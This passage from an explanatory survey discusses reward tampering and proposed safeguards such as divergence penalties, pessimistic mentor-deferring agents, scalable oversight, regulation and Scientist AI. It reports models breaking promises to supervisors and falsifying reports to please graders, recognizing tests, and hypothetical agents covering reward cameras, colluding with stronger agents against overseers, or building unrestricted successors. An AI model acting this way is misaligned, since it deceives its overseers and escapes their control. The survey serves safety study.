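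Scores from two open reward models looked light-tailed, at least on text from a language model. A search also found inputs that one of the models, Starling, overrated. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

Light tails are not enough if the errors depend on true value. In one counterexample, only mediocre responses have any error, so a strong search for high scores finds mediocre responses. Limiting the size of rewards would prevent the heavy-tailed failure but not reward intervention. In the magic-box example, the agent still covers the camera even though reward never exceeds 1.

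### A steeper penalty

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a penalty that rises faster for rare behavior. They assume that the measured reward has a correlation of r with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Let G be a policy's improvement over the base, in standard deviations of the reward under the base. They prove that

G(true) ≥ (1/r) × [G(measured) − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

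Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of π/π₀ − 1 under the new policy. It compares how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action. If r is 0.8, the measured improvement is 2 and χ² is 4, the true reward improves by at least 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 25 instead, the formula doesn't guarantee any improvement.

If an agent always follows a plan that the imitator would follow one time in a million, √χ² is about 1,000 and the KL divergence is 13.8 nats. For a plan a million times rarer, the KL divergence would double, but √χ² would rise a thousandfold. A chi-squared limit would therefore also make it much harder to exploit the imitator's smallest probabilities, though neither paper tests this.

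Where the penalty applies also matters. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step looks like a small change in actions but eventually leads to very different glucose levels. The usual KL penalty compares only the actions in each state, so it can stay small even when this happens. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher, or less negative, is better), with traffic and glucose in thousands.

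| Task | Base | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the traffic agent blocked on-ramps to raise the average speed on the highway. The tomato task is the closest to reward intervention, because the agent can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. For the language model, the two places to apply the penalty are equivalent, so the small gain comes only from using the χ² divergence.

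In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on states did better than the new penalty, at −10.24. Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at its best penalty strength, which they could identify only because they knew the true reward. Their formula for the strength depends on r, which designers would have to estimate. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds another method on the same definition of a proxy.

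### Whether developers still use the penalty

Many recent training recipes omit the KL penalty, especially for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as part of GRPO, the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, but notes that some researchers now consider it too conservative for long reasoning. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls removing it common practice and reports no over-optimization as a result. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) and *DeepTool* (2026) include the penalty in their formulas but set its strength to zero. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped it because the second copy of the model it requires did not fit in memory.

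Others keep the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies its strength by subject and uses little or none for mathematics. In *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains agents to operate computer interfaces, a small penalty kept the agent from settling too early on a narrow range of behavior and made offline tests better predictors of its online performance. These are mostly open models and research systems, so they don't establish what Anthropic, OpenAI or Google do.

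Some methods keep a penalty but measure it from a policy other than the imitator. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the recent version of the model that generated the training data, and finds that GRPO without the penalty collapses when rewards are sparse. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a moving average of the model being trained. These reference policies change along with the model, so the penalty can stabilize training without limiting how far the model eventually moves from imitating people.

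## Pessimistic agents that ask a mentor

A pessimistic agent scores each policy by the lowest expected reward that any of its plausible world-models predicts, much as the cautious imitator uses the lowest probability. Unlike an imitator, it learns its goal from a reward signal and tries to maximize that reward, so it could outperform the people it learns from. Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) defines such an agent and proves that, if it is pessimistic enough, it probably won't be the first to cause any event in a very broad class.

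### Planning for the worst plausible case

The agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and keeps the most probable ones until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. It then follows the policy π with the highest value of

min V(π, ν)

where the minimum runs over the kept models ν. V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward from following π if ν is true, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

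Suppose the agent has four world-models and two options:

| World-model | Weight | Value of a familiar action | Value of a novel intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

With β at 0.95, the agent keeps models A, B and C, because the weights of A and B add up to only 0.9. The intervention's worst-case value is then 0.1, so the agent takes the familiar action. With β at 0.85, the agent keeps only A and B. The worst-case value is then 0.9, so it intervenes. An ordinary Bayesian agent, which averages over all four models, values the intervention at 0.88 and also intervenes.

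### When the agent asks

Pessimism discourages exploration, so a mentor explores instead, as in the boxed design. At each step, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor according to their posterior weights. It compares X, the value of acting as that mentor would in that world, with Y, the worst-case value of its own best policy. It asks the mentor to choose the action if X is greater than Y plus a random positive number, or if Y is zero.

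In the example with β at 0.95, Y is 0.6. Suppose the random number is uniform between 0 and 2, and the agent is sure that the mentor would choose the intervention. If the agent draws model A, X exceeds Y by 0.4, so it asks with a probability of 20%. If it draws B, the probability is 15%, and if it draws C or D, it doesn't ask. Overall, it asks about 17% of the time. The agent is too cautious to try the intervention itself, but asking gives the mentor a chance to show that the intervention works.

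Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment is among the agent's world-models and that the mentor's true policy is among its mentor-models. They prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of the agent asking the mentor shrinks to zero. The predictions of the models the agent keeps converge to the truth about what happens under its actual policy, so the worst-case value of that policy approaches its true value. Their predictions may still differ for actions that nobody has tried. Neither result bounds how long this takes.

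The agent does more than imitate the mentor. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns a reward of 1 while tails earns 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

### Respecting precedent

In the magic-box example, suppose that improving the world earns 0.8 per step under both the distal and the proximal model, and that keeping a 1 in front of the camera earns 0.6 under the distal model and 1 under the proximal one. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models uses the lower value for each option, so it chooses to improve the world, at 0.8, over keeping the 1 in place, at 0.6. Cohen and Hutter make an informal argument along these lines.

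But the agent could also hold up the paper for one step and go back to work if the reward didn't rise. Under the distal model, the agent would lose only 0.2 in reward, once, so over a long horizon that model alone gives it only a slight reason not to run the test. Cohen and Hutter don't claim to have settled the matter, and they give the worrying argument more weight than their own reassurance.

The main safety result, the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem, gives a stronger reason. Let E be an event that has never happened, such as the agent covering the camera. The theorem relies on a second model that makes the same predictions as the true environment until E happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. Because the two models' predictions are identical until E happens, the ratio of their weights, c_E, stays the same until then.

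As long as the agent keeps this second model, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either finds an action with a higher worst-case value or, if every action scores zero, asks the mentor. The guarantee can fail only if the second model's weight drops so low that the agent discards it. This is unlikely if β is high enough, because the true environment's weight has at most a one-in-c chance of ever falling to 1/c of its starting value. Let w be that starting value. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is then at least

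1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w)

The mentor may still cause E. If the mentor never would, E probably never happens.

The theorem also requires the agent to consider every world-model that a computer could run within certain limits on time and memory. A program must be able to detect E from the agent's history and latest action within similar limits. The designers don't have to write that program or even think of E, so the guarantee covers failures nobody has anticipated.

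Two corollaries apply to reward intervention. The first is that, with the same probability, causing E doesn't help the agent get anything it values, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent has no instrumental incentive to cause it. The second is that if a program within the limits can identify actions the mentor would never take, the agent probably never takes them either.

### How pessimistic is pessimistic enough?

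Nobody knows in advance which β suffices. Suppose w is 0.01 and c_E is one in a million, which is roughly its value if the prior halves with each extra bit of program and recognizing E takes 20 extra bits. To guarantee a 99% chance of respecting the precedent, 1 − β must then be at most 10⁻¹⁰. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor choose the first N actions can greatly raise the weight of the true environment. But this doesn't change c_E, which designers can't calculate for a catastrophe they haven't thought of.

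The theorem covers only the first occurrence of an event. If the mentor wipes the camera's lens with a cloth each morning, the camera has already been covered, so the theorem no longer applies to covering it. The theorem can still cover the more specific event of covering the camera with a sheet of paper that has 1 written on it, but recognizing that event takes a longer program, which requires a higher β. An accidental test that succeeded would also do lasting damage, because it would refute the distal model and every model that predicts disaster after such a test.

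As defined, the agent is also intractable unless it considers only a very simple set of models. The paper presents it as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

A very high β may leave the agent little better than its mentor. In earlier experiments, which the paper cites, Chris Gaskett found that extreme worst-case planning did more harm than good. Cohen and Hutter still expect the agent to do modestly better than a human mentor, because with no pessimism it would far outperform people at most tasks, and they assume that performance doesn't suddenly collapse as β rises. But they discuss an agent that is 99% pessimistic, and the example above needs a β with ten nines.

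### Golden handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use an ordinary average instead of the worst case. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models allow rewards as low as −L, for some large L. The agent soon learns to expect rewards near the top of the range from −L to 1, so by its models a novel plan could raise its reward only slightly but could lower it as far as −L.

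Suppose L is 999 and models C and D predict a value of −999 for the intervention instead of 0.1. The intervention's average value is then about −99, so the agent takes the familiar action even though it considers disaster only 10% likely. If no policy has an expected value above −1, a mentor chooses the next action. A 0.2% chance of receiving −999 forever is enough to make the agent defer to a mentor. The agent also occasionally hands over to a randomly chosen mentor, to learn from good strategies it would not have tried.

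The safety theorem no longer depends on the weight of the true environment. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes E. If L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent will not cause E until a mentor has. If L is a thousand times this minimum, mentors must cause E at least 36 times before the agent can.

Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that, over T steps, the number of steps on which the agent falls short of its best mentor by a given margin grows at most slightly faster than T^(2/3). But the mentors may be needed for a long time. If the agent discounts reward by 1% per step, the schedule allows them to lead about 7% of the first trillion steps for exploration alone.

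The expected number of safety handovers is at most

L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

where γ is the discount factor. If K(E) + C is 40 bits, L has to be about 10¹². With γ at 0.99 and w at 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the bound allows about 8 × 10¹⁵ handovers. The real number could be far smaller, but each extra bit of protection doubles the limit. The constant C is also unknown, so L is as hard to choose as β.

The agent isn't computable, so any real version would have to estimate its values. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) shows how to preserve the decision to defer when planning over a finite horizon. If b bounds the error in the predicted probabilities, the agent should defer whenever its estimate is at most (L + 1) × b above the original threshold, which ensures that it defers whenever the exact agent would. This margin grows with L, so a large L is useful only with a very accurate predictor.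 If L is 999 and b is 0.0001, the margin is 0.1. If b is 0.002 instead, the margin is 2, which raises the threshold from −1 to the highest possible value, and the agent would defer at every step.

Ebtekar and Cohen raise further problems. The agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it also avoids unprecedented successes that its mentors couldn't achieve. The mentors must remain safe even in situations the agent has created. And the agent plans as if no mentor will ever take over, much as the TI-ignoring agent plans as if its reward function will never change. It therefore has no direct reason to resist a mentor, but it might build a successor without these restrictions, which a mentor could be powerless to stop.

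### Pessimism in trained systems

Cohen told Hear This Idea that pessimistic reinforcement learning was "tricky" in practice, and recommended a paper that attempts it, *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022). The paper deals with offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past behavior and can't try anything new. A common approach is to learn a world-model from the record and train a policy inside it. The policy then tends to exploit the model's mistakes about actions that aren't in the record.

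RAMBO trains the policy to increase the reward that the model predicts, and trains the model to reduce that reward while still predicting the recorded events accurately. The model therefore stays roughly accurate about familiar actions and becomes pessimistic about unfamiliar ones. The table gives total scores on a standard benchmark, where higher is better.

| Tasks | RAMBO | RAMBO without adversarial training | Best competing method |
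|---|---|---|---|
| Making simulated robots run or hop (12 datasets) | 826.2 | 694.4 | 773.0 |
| Steering a robot through a maze (6 datasets) | 67.0 | 45.8 | 378.0 |

Pessimism clearly helped in the first group, where RAMBO had the best total of the methods tested. In the mazes, every method that planned with a learned model did badly compared with the best method that used no model. Rigter and colleagues suggest that methods that plan with a learned model may be too aggressive and run into walls. For each dataset, they report the result from the best of three settings, one of which turned off the adversarial training. When they chose the settings without trying them in the environment, RAMBO's total for the first group fell to 785.5.

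RAMBO's model predicts rewards as well as events, so if nobody in the record had covered a camera, the model could learn to predict a low reward for doing so. However, the benchmark tests movement, not tampering, and RAMBO has no mentor to ask.

For language models, developers can make the reward model pessimistic instead of the world-model. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Their method, PET, repeatedly picks answers by best-of-n sampling and lowers the scores of those answers relative to reference answers. The reward model is still trained to predict people's choices, which keeps it from lowering the scores of every good answer.

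In a test on summarizing text, best-of-n sampling beat human-written summaries 32.0% of the time with the original reward model and 39.2% with the pessimistic one. A policy trained on the pessimistic reward with no KL penalty moved far from the original data but still performed about as well as leading methods or better. This suggests that designers may not need to penalize every unusual answer if the reward model scores conservatively the answers it would otherwise overrate. PET's theoretical guarantee is narrower because it compares the result only with policies that the data cover.

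Another approach, which Ebtekar and Cohen mention, is to train several reward models and maximize the lowest score. If three models score one answer at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 and another at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, the second is chosen because its lowest score is 0.5 rather than 0.2. This protects against errors that only some of the models make. But models that learned from the same signal might all have missed the same distinction, such as the one between the box and the camera.

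### Asking for help without a posterior

These ideal agents are impossible to run because they keep a posterior over every plausible world. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid keeping one by having the agent judge how similar its situation is to earlier ones. In their setting, every action at each step has some chance of causing an irreparable disaster. The agent never observes those chances, but it can ask a mentor what to do.

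Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of steps grows, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, so that knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent choose in another. The agent never asks about most sections, so it has to guess in them, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up until catastrophe is almost certain.

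The outlook is better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough that an agent could learn it if mistakes were harmless. Plaut and colleagues also assume what they call local generalization, meaning that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is almost as safe in similar ones. Their algorithm learns to predict the mentor's action, and asks for help unless the mentor has already recommended that action in a similar enough situation. As the number of steps grows, the agent's total risk of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks goes to zero.

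*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to earning reward. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and acts separately. This is stricter than Cohen and Hutter's test, which compares the agent and mentor from wherever the agent has ended up. If one action leads to permanent high reward and another to permanent low reward, an agent that chose the second would pass Cohen and Hutter's test, because the mentor could do no better from there, but it would fail the stricter test at almost every step.

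They prove that both the total shortfall in reward and the number of questions grow roughly as

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

over T steps, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The share of steps with a question therefore goes to zero, but often very slowly. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would take about 32,000 questions in one dimension, 534,000 in ten and 934,000 in a hundred. Plaut and colleagues expect that giving the agent some data at the start could improve this significantly. The algorithm also needs to observe its situation fully and measure similarity perfectly, and reliable detection of unfamiliar situations is still an open problem.

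In both papers, the agent learns only from the mentor's answers and ignores any reward signal. Like an imitator, it therefore has no signal to seize, whether or not it is pessimistic about its reward. The theorems also guarantee only that it will do nearly as well as its mentor.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) removes the mentor. Its agent starts with a policy that works well in familiar cases and may decline to act in unfamiliar ones. If the cases come independently from a fixed distribution, the agent's average shortfall goes to zero while it prioritizes avoiding irreparable errors. The bound on the shortfall worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions, so it is most useful when a few numbers can describe each case. The agent also needs a safe way to do nothing, which a surgical robot halfway through an operation may not have.

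## What the designs cost in capability

Most of these designs give up some capability in exchange for a weaker incentive to seize reward. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, for example, avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. The table compares the capability each design gives up.

| Design | Planning horizon | Can it outdo people? | Human time | Range of action | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
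| Current-RF optimizer | Unlimited | Yes | Writing or checking the reward function | Situations the reward function can score | Training about 2 to 4 times slower with MCVL's check |
| Agent that infers its goal | Unlimited | Yes | Demonstrations and corrections | Unrestricted | High, because it plans for many possible goals |
| Boxed agent | One episode | Probably | An operator in every episode, and sometimes a mentor | Text shown to one person | Too much to run exactly |
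| MONA | One step, plus the overseer's foresight | Yes, if people can recognize a good step | Judging each step in training | Unrestricted | Ordinary training plus the overseer's ratings |
| Imitator | As long as the demonstrator's | Mainly in speed and consistency | Demonstrations, and answers when it is unsure | What people have demonstrated | Low, but the cautious version is impractical for large models |
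| Quantilizer | As long as its base's | Somewhat | Little beyond what its base needs | What its base might do | About 1/q samples per decision |
| Agent held close to an imitator | Unlimited | Yes | Ratings, unless a program can check the results | Mostly what the imitator might do | A second model in memory |
| Pessimistic agent | Unlimited | Modestly | Answers from a mentor | Mostly familiar actions | Too much to run exactly |

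### Costs that change with capability

Agents that ask a mentor need less help per decision as they learn, but the total can still rise if people use them more. An agent that makes one decision a minute and asks for help with one in a thousand would ask about once every 17 hours. A thousand copies working ten times as fast would ask ten questions a minute. If each answer took five minutes, fifty people would have to be answering questions at all times.

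Computation should also become less of a burden, at least for designs that people can already run. A quantilizer with q at 0.001 needs about a thousand samples per decision whether its model is weak or strong, so its running cost falls as computing gets cheaper. No hardware could run the exact pessimistic agent. Cohen described the practical version to Hear This Idea as tricky. It used Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that estimate a quantity and how uncertain that estimate is, and he was struggling to make them run efficiently.

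The more capable an agent is, the more valuable the plans it forgoes. Suppose an agent can earn 1 point a day from routine work, or spend 30 days building a tool and then earn 3 points a day. Building the tool earns more only over periods longer than 45 days, so an agent with a ten-day horizon would never build it. An agent that couldn't build the tool anyway would lose nothing from this limit, but a more capable one would lose two thirds of its long-run earnings. The safe horizon also gets shorter as the agent learns to take control faster, so designers would have to tighten the limit just as it began to sacrifice more reward.

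Imitators have a related problem. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said that predicting a person's writing well may take more cognitive ability than the person has. A perfect imitator would use all that ability to produce text no more effective than the person's own. He thought developers might be able to use the extra ability by retraining the imitator for another goal, though he was unsure how easy that would be. If he is right, the owners of a better imitator would have more reason to retrain it and stop using it as an imitator.

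### The rewards of training on reward

In the same interview, Cohen called language models reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones", and said their strength came from imitating human text. Reward training has since contributed much more. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported on a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek had started with a model that only predicted text and trained it with rewards for correct, properly formatted answers. This training raised its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%.

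Some of this gain may come from making good answers more likely rather than from new abilities. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that base models could match or outperform their reward-trained versions when both had many attempts at each problem. A quantilizer might therefore recover much of the benefit without further training. But it would need a reliable way to pick the right answer and would have to generate many samples every time, whereas a reward-trained model often succeeds at the first attempt.

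The restrictions reduce capability more as tasks get longer. The research organization METR estimated in March 2025 that the length of software tasks that leading models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, a one-hour limit that initially covered the longest such task would cover only an eighth of the longest one 21 months later.

Companies have an obvious reason to avoid designs that limit capability. Cohen conceded that a boxed agent could not interact quickly with the economy, and his interviewer expected businesses to build AI without such a constraint by default. Developers have already dropped the KL penalty from many training recipes where it seemed unnecessary. They are more likely to accept a restriction that also makes training more stable or improves the product than one that only prevents a future takeover.

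### Evidence that training produces reward-seeking

Even if a company accepted the loss of capability from one of these designs, training might not preserve the intended goal. A model may write good code because its users want it, or because its grader, the program that scores its work in training, rewards it. Both motives lead to the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what users want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the motives by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the tested model on fictional memos, articles and other documents generated by a language model. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and another authority, such as users, preferred the opposite. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. About 4,600 documents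 covered each authority's preference. If each copy then favored the style it associated with the grader, its beliefs about the grader were affecting its behavior.

The authorities had to conflict because, in early trials with only one authority, models inferred that the others shared its preference. The researchers left the preferences out of the prompt because, when they included them, GPT-5.5 assumed the conflict was a test and wrote its code the way users wanted.

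To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader, which the researchers attribute to weaknesses in its training.

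They then tested four checkpoints (saved stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. Their choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

Another test put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

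| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task multiplied the model's odds of breaking a promise by about 2 at the early stage and about 68 at the late stage. The late model's 87% rate was close to its rate before it trained on the documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. But believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep most of them. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

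Training that specifically encourages cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its tests. On one coding style, that version shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

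These results apply to particular coding and honesty tasks and to models without safety training. The rise during o3's training was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others, and the models did not always recall what the documents had taught them. The effect may also depend on how a model is trained. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong contributor vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reward training, and did not find the effect.

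*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by Højmark and colleagues, warns that reward-seeking may be hard to train away. If developers penalize a model for breaking promises, the model may learn only that this grader penalizes them. The model would then behave well in later tests without caring more about honesty.

### Why varied training may favor it

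Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers tested it on several training setups. The framework predicts that, for the same computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. This prediction does not establish how strongly any particular commercial model seeks reward.

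The essay *Physics of RL* helps explain why with a simpler model. The model divides a system's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on task-specific skills. If reasoning about reward helps, training makes it more common, and some of the increase carries over to other tasks. Suppose there are 100 tasks and a fifth of the increase on each one carries over to every other. Then reasoning about reward receives 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8 units of reinforcement for every unit received by a trick that is useful on only one task. It could therefore become dominant even if it was rare at first.

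The result depends on how much carries over and on whether reasoning about reward gives any advantage. The essay describes several of its own assumptions as unrealistic, including the assumption that ordinary improvement at a task does not help a reward-seeker do it. One commenter objected that the model ignores how much training it takes to learn. If reward-seeking depends on the same specific skills, it might be more effective to train those skills directly.

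Other motives could also spread this way. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that do well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Training can also encourage better traits. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded OpenAI models for beneficial behavior in realistic situations and found improvements on dozens of alignment benchmarks, including in areas the training did not cover. This is encouraging, but a model that had become better at working out what graders want might also score well on these benchmarks.

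These findings matter less for the boxed agent and the pessimistic agent. Both are supposed to maximize reward, so a system that cares about its grader is close to what their safety arguments assume. An agent meant to pursue a goal inferred from people is more vulnerable. If developers trained it heavily on graded tasks after giving it that goal, concern for the grader might replace the goal, and the design's causal diagram would no longer describe the agent.

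### Do trained agents aim at reward?

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained agents generally won't make reward their main goal. On this view, training uses reward to strengthen whatever computations led to it. An agent can learn to act in ways that bring reward without having a concept of reward. Højmark and colleagues mention an agent that was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right, which is a different goal from getting the coin or getting reward.

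If Turner is right, deliberate tampering is also less likely. Reward can strengthen only what an agent has already done, so if the agent never tampers in training, nothing directly reinforces tampering. An agent that cares about something other than reward might avoid tampering because doing so would change its goals.

Cohen answers this kind of view in the Center for AI Policy interview by saying that reinforcement learning is meant to produce agents that choose actions to maximize reward. He expects the most successful agents in a complicated world to explore what brings reward with an open mind and then act on what they learn. An agent that works out where its reward comes from can adapt when the coin moves, while one with a fixed habit such as running to the right fails. Cohen accepts that people are different, since many would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they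 wanted. He doesn't know what in human development accounts for this.

Turner and Cohen disagree partly about which agents will exist. Turner's argument best fits a network that applies habits from training, while Cohen's best fits an agent that keeps investigating what brings reward in new situations. The o3 results count against a strong version of Turner's claim, because beliefs about the grader changed what the models did. But breaking a promise to please a grader differs from seizing control of it, and the study didn't test whether the models valued reward for its own sake.

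In the discussion of *Physics of RL*, its author said that the model does not specify whether a reward-seeker thinks about what the grader wants, what will change its own parameters, or what number a memory cell holds. A system that asked what a good grader would reward might behave well even with no grader present, while one that cared about the number in the memory cell would have the motive in Cohen's argument. This is again the difference between the distal and proximal models, and the available measurements do not show which one a trained system would adopt.

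*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that language models in four games with built-in loopholes, one involving reward tampering, often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. This makes it less likely that models would never discover tampering, but a loophole in a game is much easier to find than a way to take lasting control of a real reward system.

### One safe agent among many

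If each company decides for itself whether to give up capability for a safe design, some agents will probably lack one. One proposed defense is scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems supervise somewhat stronger ones in a chain that starts with people. Cohen thinks this fails if the overseers seek reward, just as reward-seeking guards would fail, because the strongest agent could offer every overseer the maximum reward. The overseers would need little coordination, since they would only have to do nothing while the strongest agent acted.

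For example, suppose an overseer expects an average reward of 0.6 per step for honest work, and the stronger agent offers it 1 per step forever. If the overseer would get nothing after a failed takeover, it gains by staying silent when it thinks the offer is more than 60% likely to be fulfilled. People could also offer it 1 per step for honesty, but they couldn't protect that reward as well as a much more powerful agent could.

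This argument assumes that the overseer plans far enough ahead to value the offer and trusts the stronger agent to keep its promise. Early in the chain, people might also offer a large reward for reporting a plot and act on the report in time. The argument would not apply to imitators, because they have no reward to protect. Cohen compares a chain of imitators to an organization of people and favors building one.

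A single safe agent would still offer little protection against many unsafe ones. A boxed agent can't defend the world outside its room, and an imitator may be no better than people at stopping an agent that can defeat people. If safety makes an agent slower or weaker, the most dangerous agents will also be the hardest for it to stop. Cohen therefore supports rules for everyone who could build a dangerous agent, instead of relying on some developers to choose a safer design.

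### Limits on long-term planning agents

In 2024, Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed such rules in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning with a long horizon. The proposal would prohibit developers from building such agents above a certain level of capability until someone knows how to make them safe.

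The proposal does not rely on safety tests, because a valid test would have to give the agent a real opportunity to escape control. Developers could try to deceive the agent with a simulation, but an agent that recognized the simulation would have a reason to behave well until it was released. Cohen warns that such tests could work in hundreds of papers over several years, then fail on the first agent able to recognize them. GPT-5.5's reaction to the conflict between grader and users shows that current models can already recognize some tests, though not that they would use this ability to escape.

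Regulators would therefore have to estimate how dangerous an agent would be before anyone built it. They could list the abilities an agent would need to take over infrastructure, then estimate the computing power and training required to produce those abilities. Cohen calls a threshold based on computing power crude, but thinks it could exempt smaller systems. He would also exempt systems that only imitate people. For other countries, he suggests treaties with ways to verify compliance, or restrictions on access to the necessary hardware.

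The limits would also stop some harmless and valuable agents. Cohen admits this and is not optimistic that anyone can draw a tight boundary around the dangerous ones. A threshold for computing power would need regular revision, because better training methods can produce the same ability with less computing power. The definition could also miss an agent if its developers intended it to have a short horizon but its training accidentally favored long-term planning, as happened in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

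Cohen acknowledged in the interview that a law strong enough to solve the problem might not be politically feasible yet. He suggested export controls on hardware and more openness about companies' safety tests as interim steps. The opposition to California's SB 1047 supports his caution. That bill was narrower, covering AI that caused mass casualties or at least half a billion dollars in damage, and did not directly address loss of control. Investors and some academics still strongly opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

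### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and others propose giving up agency altogether in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their Scientist AI would explain observations and answer questions, but would not pursue goals in the world. One part would generate possible theories and weigh them by how well they explained the data. Another would use those theories to estimate the probability of an answer. If several theories fitted equally well but disagreed about the answer, the system should report the uncertainty instead of choosing one.

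Scientist AI would have no reward to protect, and people would have to carry out any plan based on its answers. They could also use it to check another AI agent's actions. Before the agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and a separate program would block the action if the estimate was too high. This would preserve more of the agent's usefulness than a ban, but each decision would take extra computing power. Errors in the estimate would either block useful work or let harmful actions through.

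The main difficulty is that people can turn a good predictor into an agent. A short program could repeatedly ask the predictor which action would most probably achieve a goal, take that action and ask again. The combined system would have a goal even though the predictor had none, and it could plan as far ahead as the predictor could forecast. Even without such a program, an answer can change the event it predicts, as when a forecast of a bank's failure causes people to withdraw their money. The designers would have to ensure that training never rewarded the predictor for choosing answers that made themselves come true.

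In June 2025, Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero to develop the idea. If it succeeds, a safer alternative will be available, but a company that wants an autonomous agent could still decline to use it, even as a check on the agent's actions.
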